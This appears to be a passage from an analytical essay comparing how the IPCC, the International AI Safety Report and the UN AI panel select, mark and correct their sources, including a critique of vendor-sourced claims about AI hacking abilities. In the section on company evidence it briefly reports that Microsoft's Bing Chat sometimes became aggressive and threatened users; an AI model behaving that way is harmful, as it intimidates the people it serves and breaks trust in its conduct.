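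The journalist Donna Laframboise, a critic of the IPCC, tried to measure how many of the sources cited in its 2007 assessment were unreviewed. Her 43 volunteers counted 5,587 unreviewed sources among 18,531 references, according to Reason's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Loose Relationship with Peer-Reviewed Science*. Reason calls this "fully one-third", but it is 30%. Three people checked each section and Laframboise used the lowest of their counts, so the method probably did not exaggerate the total. Reason also says that the IPCC already required authors to flag such sources, and that they ignored the rule.

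The share appears to be much higher in the Report. In the four runs of 50 references counted earlier from the February 2026 edition, 142 of the 200 entries (71%) did not come from a journal, conference or book. The comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to show that the Report's writers need a source rule more than most IPCC authors do.

IPCC member governments acted on the review at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. The IPCC (2011) announced that it had implemented the recommendations on grey literature, and it adopted a list of unacceptable sources. An earlier version of the IPCC procedures had an annex only for unpublished and unreviewed sources, but the present annex covers all literature.

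The current annex, however, does not require authors to flag unreviewed sources, and it puts all sources in one reference list. As with the Report, readers have to work out from the journal or publisher whether a source was reviewed. This is easier in climate science, where most reviewed papers carry the name of a journal, than in AI, where many references are to arXiv, so the flag that the Council recommended would be more useful in an AI assessment.

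At the same meeting, the IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting errors. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which logs the claim and passes it to the leaders of the relevant working group. If the chapter's authors agree they made a mistake, the IPCC posts an erratum on its website. If they disagree, people who did not write the chapter examine the claim. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the IPCC can post a "contested erratum" to let readers know about it.

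### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first assessment, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July 2026. The members first met in March and wrote it in about three months. In its launch statement, the United Nations (2026) promised a comprehensive report in 2027.

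The panel explains its choice of sources only in very general terms. Its assessment reflects "the best available evidence at the time of publication", and the members had "full discretion" over what to include. They do not define good evidence, give priority to reviewed work or exclude any type of source. They do not define confidence terms or describe any outside review of the draft, although they plan to consult external experts later. A section on evidence gaps lists questions the panel cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies.

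The reference list has 386 entries and does not mark unreviewed or industry sources. An entry often shows that a source is a preprint or a company web page, but the main text may not indicate this. For example, the panel writes that an AI healthcare assistant "has demonstrated 93% diagnostic accuracy", compared with 85% for a foreign product. The source is an article in the trade magazine *Scientific Computing World* about an assistant from the Russian company SberHealth, but the company and the magazine are named only in the reference list. Under the IPCC's rule, a magazine would not normally be an acceptable source for such a result.

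Reference 214, which the panel cites on the worldwide adoption of AI, is a "company communication" that OpenAI issued with a funding round, and the entry has no link. The IPCC requires authors who cite a document that is not publicly available to supply a copy for reviewers.

The panel also cites the Report itself, listing the February 2026 edition twice, as references 10 and 21. It cites that edition for several claims, including that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. To find the original source, a reader must also check the Report's reference list. When another body cites the Report as a whole, its citation omits any asterisk the Report gave the original source.

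In the launch statement, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, described the facts in the assessment as "independently verified". Independent experts wrote the assessment, but they do not describe anyone verifying the companies' figures.

### The complaint about company sources

In *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (July 2026), the security blogger flyingpenguin accused the panel of presenting a company's marketing as science. The complaint concerns a two-page box about the hacking abilities of advanced AI models, especially Anthropic's Mythos. According to the blogger, the box relies entirely on references 16 and 17, which are Anthropic web pages, and reference 72, a Mozilla blog post about using Mythos to find bugs in the Firefox browser. Twenty pages earlier, the panel had warned that assurance about AI safety largely depends on "developer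 goodwill".

Some details of the complaint are wrong. The box cites references 17, 72 and 229, but not reference 16, which appears elsewhere in the assessment. Reference 229 is the Report's first Key Update, which the panel cites for a remark about biological and other physical threats. The blogger also wrote that the panel cited nothing published after Anthropic's launch material of 7 April, but it cited Mozilla's post from May.

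The main criticism holds up, because the panel cites no independent test for any of the box's claims about hacking. In one respect the sourcing is even weaker than the blogger says, because the panel gives five examples of what the models achieved and only the one about Firefox has a reference. The four without one include a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a score of 83.1% on a test called CyberGym.

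Even the Firefox example is inconsistent. The panel reports a "1,000% surge" in flaws discovered, from about 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Those figures amount to an increase of at least 1,310%, a discrepancy that a routine check would have caught.

The claims may still be true. Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed in its own browser, and outsiders can confirm a software flaw once its details are public, but they have a much harder time finding out how many attempts a model needed or how much human help it had.

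The blogger also criticised the panel for leaving out contrary evidence. In April 2026, the group AISLE reported that it had reproduced Anthropic's best-known examples with eight open-weight models. The panel does not cite this work, although it is mandated to document disagreement as well as consensus. The blogger goes too far in calling the OpenBSD example "disproven", since recovering a known flaw is easier than finding it first. But the AISLE result is relevant to whether only the most advanced models have such abilities. The blogger is also not neutral, having argued since April that Anthropic misstates what its models can do.

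As a remedy, flyingpenguin proposed that "no capability claim enters a UN scientific assessment on vendor citation alone". The IPCC has no such rule and accepts industry reports if its authors check them. The IPCC's ban on blogs would have excluded Mozilla's post, which is the best source for the number of Firefox fixes, while Anthropic's pages could have qualified as industry reports. For AI, the publisher's interest in a claim is therefore a better reason for caution than the format of the source.

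| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admission rule** | Priority for reviewed work; authors check every source; blogs and some other types banned | Only "high-quality" sources, reviewed or not, under the 2024 principles | None stated |
| **Marking** | No duty to mark unreviewed or industry sources | Asterisk for industry sources, nothing for review status | None |
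| **Confidence terms** | Defined scales for confidence and likelihood | Terms such as "likely", without a defined scale | No defined scale |
| **Access to sources** | Reviewers can request unpublished material, and the secretariat stores it | Reference list, mostly with links; no stated archive | Reference list, with some links missing; no stated archive |
| **Correction procedure** | Written protocol and public errata | No apparent list of errata; Key Updates add new evidence | None stated; the panel plans further reports and briefs |

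*How the three bodies handle sources.*

### Which IPCC practices would suit AI, and what they would cost

The most useful practice to copy is having a named person check each source. At ten minutes each, checking all 1,451 references in the February 2026 edition of the Report would take about 240 hours, or roughly eight hours for each of the 30 or so writers. A long system card would take more time, but a product page cited only to show that a product exists would take much less. The writers have presumably read most of their sources anyway, so the extra work would mainly be recording what they found. In the glacier case, a few minutes spent following WWF's reference would probably have been enough to find the error.

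Storing copies would take even less work. Software can save a web page in seconds, and a person would need perhaps a few days to handle the pages it fails to save. The IPCC stores only material that is hard to obtain, but an AI assessment should also keep copies of public company pages, because companies can change them without notice. The secretariat could keep the copies private if copyright prevented publication.

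Confidence terms suit a field with weak evidence, provided that the writers do not attach a number to every claim. Terms such as "low confidence" require only a judgement about the quality and consistency of the evidence. A likelihood of at least 90% is harder to justify when there are only a few preprints on a question. Agreeing on definitions might take the writers a day or two, and applying them would add some work to each section. The lead writers would also have to compare sections, or the report could have the same inconsistency that the InterAcademy Council found at the IPCC.

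The IPCC also consults the Coordinating Lead Authors to ensure that its summaries for policymakers match the underlying chapters. The Report's writers could do the same in about a day per section. This might have caught the mistake in the 2026 summary box, which described flaws planted by competition organisers as "present in real software". The IPCC also requires governments to approve its summaries line by line. Doing this for the Report would take far longer and would end its writers' independence from governments. For a synthesis report, the IPCC sets aside five to seven working days of a full session to approve the summary and adopt the longer text.

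The IPCC's review periods are hard to fit into a yearly schedule. The two rounds must last at least six and eight weeks, or fourteen weeks in total, not counting revisions. That is longer than the UN panel had to write its entire assessment. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) noted in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that a one-year cycle is already much faster than the IPCC's. A single round of six to eight weeks would be more realistic. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' answers would take little extra time and would let outsiders see whether anyone had questioned a source. In the glacier case, such comments showed that reviewers had raised doubts.

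Giving priority to reviewed work would be reasonable, but only where a reviewed source exists. The IPCC's deadline for journal acceptance would do more harm because it would keep new preprints out of an AI assessment for months or, at slow journals, up to two years.

An AI assessment would need a faster and broader correction protocol than the IPCC's. The IPCC's support staff can correct a simple typing error without a review. But if the authors deny a mistake, the time limits for appointing and hearing from two successive groups of reviewers add up to eight months. By then, the next yearly edition of an AI assessment might be almost ready. A small standing group with a deadline of a few weeks would be more useful.

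The IPCC also limits its protocol to errors that its report authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. The protocol would therefore probably not cover a preprint that seemed sound at the cut-off date but whose authors later withdrew it. AI assessments rely on preprints far more heavily, so they face a much greater risk of this and would need to warn readers about withdrawn sources even when the assessment's writers had done nothing wrong.

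## What critics say about the source base

Few people seem to have criticised the International AI Safety Report's sources in print, and those who have do not object to preprints. A 2024 paper on the interim edition makes the most direct criticism, that the Report's rule for citing sources excludes too much evidence. The reference lists would support some harsher objections, such as that contributors cite their own papers, but nobody appears to have published them.

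When the interim edition came out, The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review". The outlet described the sources neutrally, as peer-reviewed papers combined with other influential literature.

The interim edition has a section called "Differing views", where members of the Expert Advisory Panel could formally object. Only one of the 32 members used it. Ciarán Seoighe, nominated by Ireland, found the general tone "excessively negative". He also asked future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and public information, and to discuss human rights assessments. He did not mention sources. According to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'*, he said the January 2025 edition did acknowledge AI's potential benefits.

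The silence of the other 31 members is weak evidence that they approved of the sources, because they were commenting on a text with more than 850 references and checking them was not part of their job.

### Evidence that companies keep private

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists several limitations of the interim edition, including that it relied only on published work its writers considered high-quality and had "no mechanism to incorporate classified or proprietary data" or to consider the public's views. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held with Oxford researchers in July 2024.

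Pouget and colleagues argue that a synthesis of published work will always be somewhat out of date, because AI companies hold much of the newest information, including test results and figures on how people use their products, and do not publish it. They suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as government AI safety institutes, collect the data and remove sensitive details before sharing it.

At least two of the paper's 24 authors had worked on the report. Kwan Yee Ng was in the interim edition's writing group, and Claire Dennis, a joint first author, is listed in the Secretariat of the January 2025 edition. The authors called the limitations "inevitable compromises" and the edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks.

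A great advantage of requiring publication is that readers can look up the evidence. If the report cited confidential data, a minister's adviser would have to trust the writers' account of it, and would be worse off than with a company's published system card. An intermediary would solve this problem only if it published enough detail for outsiders to judge the results.

Bengio partly accepted the criticism before Pouget and colleagues made it. In his note at the end of the interim edition, he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next one. It is unclear whether any submission changed the choice of sources. The later reference lists include many company documents, so the rule does allow companies' evidence once they publish it. How different the Report would look if companies published the rest of their evidence can't be determined from these lists.

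### Official authority for unreviewed findings

Suh and colleagues warn that policymakers may give "excessive credibility" to preprints whose results nobody has confirmed. They were writing about AI policy research in general, but the Report may increase this danger, because a finding from a preprint by three people reappears in a publication written by about 100 experts and backed by many governments. Other authors may then cite the Report instead of the preprint, as the UN's AI panel has done for some claims.

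In a summary box of the February 2026 edition, the writers described flaws planted for a competition as "present in real software". A policymaker who trusts the edition would conclude more than the competition justified. The writers introduced this mistake themselves, so it didn't result from citing unreviewed sources, and they could have made the same mistake when summarizing an article in *Nature*.

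The Report can also make readers more sceptical of a preprint. Policymakers hear about new AI studies anyway, often from the news or from the company that ran them. The first Key Update told them that many studies of AI and biological weapons lacked peer review and replication, a caveat that a company would probably leave out of its press release.

In the interim edition, Bengio wanted the next edition to be "more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are", at least in some cases. The writers have since done this for some studies, for example by noting the small samples in earlier research on biological risks. Suh and colleagues recommend labelling preprints more clearly, which would help where the report has not yet done so.

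Counting preprints cannot show how much undue authority they gain, because a writer may cite one as proof, as an example or to criticise it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study of public comments to US agencies. They recorded who cited preprints but not the context of each citation, so they could not tell what effect the commenters intended. They add that preprints may broaden a policymaker's options if they represent a range of findings, but not if somebody selected them to support one position. Finding out which is true of the Report would require reading the sentences around its references.

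### Companies as witnesses in their own case

Pouget and colleagues also warned that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could affect companies' decisions about which data to share. They were discussing future assessments, but the warning applies equally to the system cards the Report already cites.

A company can mislead readers by omitting information, even if everything it publishes is true. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind them. The Report therefore has no such account to cite, and its asterisks mark only the company documents it does cite.

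Bengio tried to address the conflict of interest from the start by excluding company representatives' comments from the interim edition, though he still cited companies' research. He later dropped the exclusion. The January 2025 edition lists 14 companies as reviewers, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 18, including OpenAI for the first time. Developers can now comment on how the Report describes their own system cards. This may prevent factual mistakes, but it also lets them ask for kinder wording. Publishing the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does, would show which of these happened.

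For many questions, companies are the only source of evidence. They sometimes publish results that embarrass them, and the report's writers have the final say over how to describe those results. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the UN's panel for relying on developers' evidence without explaining how it corrected for their interests, but they did not ask the panel to stop using that evidence.

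The asterisks in the February 2026 edition show that companies supply much of its evidence, but they don't show that this evidence is biased. To show bias, someone would have to compare companies' results with independent researchers' results on the same question, which is impossible where only the company has access.

Company influence can also reach the Report through university research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that these papers are cited more, and that their own citations are more insular and favour recent work more strongly. The finding concerns AI research in general, but it suggests that influence among scientists, the sixth indicator of quality in the January 2025 edition, may favour industry-funded papers. Many of these papers would not carry the Report's asterisk for company sources, because their authors work at universities.

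### Disciplines, languages and regions

The most detailed response to the January 2025 edition, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), came out about a week later. It criticises the edition for treating safety mainly as a property of AI models. Roel Dobbe researches system safety at Delft University of Technology. This engineering discipline studies how accidents arise from people, organisations and machines acting together.

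Dobbe argues that a model's reliability doesn't determine its safety, so someone who tests only the model can misjudge how safe it is. An accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots receive new measurements and know how to react to sudden changes.

Dobbe directs this criticism at the edition's concepts, not its reference list, and he cites several arXiv preprints himself. But the concepts probably affect which sources the writers choose. Writers who think of safety as a property of models will look for machine learning papers and may overlook accident investigations or studies of how operators behave. Seoighe similarly asks for a "socio-technical" assessment of AI's effects on society.

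Dobbe also acknowledges that the edition discusses system safety and non-technical problems such as competitive pressure, though he wanted this in the executive summary. The February 2026 edition draws on economics for its section on jobs and on research into vaccines and carbon capture for its section on resilience, so its writers clearly read outside machine learning. But the counts of journal articles and preprints are a poor measure of the balance between disciplines, because either kind of source may be about economics or machine learning.

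Pouget and colleagues observed that only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, took part in the interim edition, and wrote that assessments may need to use sources in many languages. They did not accuse the report's writers of preferring English sources, and nobody else seems to have either.

The objection would have some basis. References 41–127 in the interim edition all have English titles, partly because machine learning researchers around the world publish in English. These 87 entries include a study of China's data centres and papers on models built in China and Abu Dhabi. But evidence of harm, such as a court ruling or a local survey of workers, may exist only in Hindi or Portuguese. Casper and his co-authors point to India, where caste, religion and 22 official languages create forms of disadvantage that Western research on fairness often overlooks.

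The writers have since consulted more widely. The interim edition thanked five outside organisations, all based in Britain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 30 civil society reviewers, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia and the Indian trade association NASSCOM. Such reviewers can point out local research that the writers missed. Researchers could test whether they did by recording the language and the authors' countries for a random sample of references in each edition.

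### Contributors who cite their own work

The Report's contributors often cite their own work, though no critic seems to have accused them of doing so too much. Of the same 87 references in the interim edition, at least 15 (17%) have an author who also worked on that edition as Chair, scientific lead, writer or senior adviser. The number may be higher, because the reference list omits some names when a paper has many authors. Yejin Choi, a member of the writing group, co-wrote three of the 15. Another of the 15 is *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a preprint with Bengio as first author and Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, as last.

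A fairly high number of citations to contributors' own work is unavoidable when the contributors are leading researchers in a small field. One of the 15 papers introduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the edition's glossary describes as widely used. Leaving the paper out because Dawn Song, a senior adviser, and Mantas Mazeika, a writer, had helped create the test would have made the edition worse.

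The contributors do not seem to have used the exception for unreviewed sources mainly to cite their own work. Nine of their 15 papers in the sample (60%) came from journals or conferences, compared with about 43% of the other 72 entries. The sample is too small to show that their sources were better than the rest, but nothing in it suggests they were worse.

In one case, the writers also cited a direct challenge to a contributor's work. Reference 123, co-written by Rishi Bommasani of the writing group, describes "emergent abilities", which appear suddenly as language models grow. Reference 124 is about whether these abilities are a mirage created by how researchers measure them.

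The 17% figure has no obvious benchmark. To call it excessive, a critic would need to know how much of the relevant research the contributors produced, or how often independent reviewers of the same subject cite them. The figure also cannot show whether a contributor's paper displaced a better one by someone else. When a contributor has written a source, as with *Deep Ignorance*, the writers could ask a colleague without ties to the paper to decide whether and how to cite it.

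### What the writers left out

Dobbe complained that the January 2025 edition presents its risks "without broader reflection on how complete these lists are". The edition also does not explain how the contributors decided which risks to include. The same criticism could apply to its sources, since the Introduction describes no search method, but Dobbe did not make that point.

Climate assessments have long worked in a similar way. *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* (2025) says that subject experts, often in teams, have traditionally found and selected the literature for IPCC reports, but that the literature's rapid growth has made this increasingly difficult. AI research is also growing quickly, so the IPCC's example is a reason to accept expert selection for now, but not to assume that it will keep working.

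Reviews that publish their search methods also have gaps. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review of the harms of large AI models, limited its structured search to English-language papers from January 2018 to July 2023. The search still returned many preprints, and the review used citations as a rough guide to their impact. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review, excludes preprints. A keyword search for AI safety would also have missed the articles on vaccine purchasing that the Report's writers used.

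Unlike the Report, these two reviews let readers see what kinds of research they leave out. For example, someone looking for research published in French, or after July 2023, can see that the first review will not include it.

Reference counts can't test this objection, because they cover only the sources the writers included. A better test would be to choose one question, such as AI's effect on young workers, search for all the studies available before the cut-off date, and compare them with those the Report cites. A few such checks would show whether the selection leans towards one answer, but not why the writers left out each study.

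### The cost of demanding stronger evidence

Most of these objections would lead to stricter rules. Stephen Casper and his co-authors warn of the opposite mistake, demanding so much evidence that governments act too late. Their paper is about regulation, though, and does not criticise the Report's sources. Casper was in the Report's writing group, and the interim edition thanks his co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

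These critics criticize calls for "evidence-based AI policy". California Governor Gavin Newsom used such language when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. That year, Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, meaning those that are costly or hard to reverse.

Casper and colleagues first claim that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Researchers can measure a language model's openly biased statements more easily than its subtler biases. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence beforehand; the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. AI researchers are also wealthier and less diverse than the public, and many receive money from technology companies. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore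 neglect some risks more than others.

They add that industries have exploited such demands before. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted doubt about the science and then argued that it was too uncertain to justify action.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use, while process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their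 count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had adopted one each.

They answer the complaint that the rules would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also address the fear that the rules would lead to stricter ones, saying this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers.

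The historical part of the argument is weaker than the rest because all four debates concerned dangers that turned out to be real. To learn how much evidence a government should wait for, one would also have to study early warnings that proved false and what was lost by acting on them.

The disagreement with Bommasani and his co-authors is also narrower than it first appears, because they ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policies. Seven of those 17 researchers contributed to the interim edition, two as writers and five as senior advisers, so Casper worked on it alongside people whose position he later criticised. The mandate ruled out policy recommendations, so they did not have to agree on how much evidence a government needs.

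The argument is a good reason for the Report to admit weak sources. If the writers accepted only peer-reviewed work, the newest risks would seem to have almost no evidence behind them, and a company opposed to regulation could quote the Report to say so. The writers can instead cite a preprint, call it preliminary and let governments decide whether such evidence justifies a precaution.

The claim that the evidence is biased also raises a problem that no rule for choosing sources can solve. Peer review does not remove industry's influence, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The report's writers also cannot correct for documents that companies avoid creating. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email about a design's dangers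 in court. If governments required independent assessments and incident reports, the writers of later editions could cite those where they now have only a system card.
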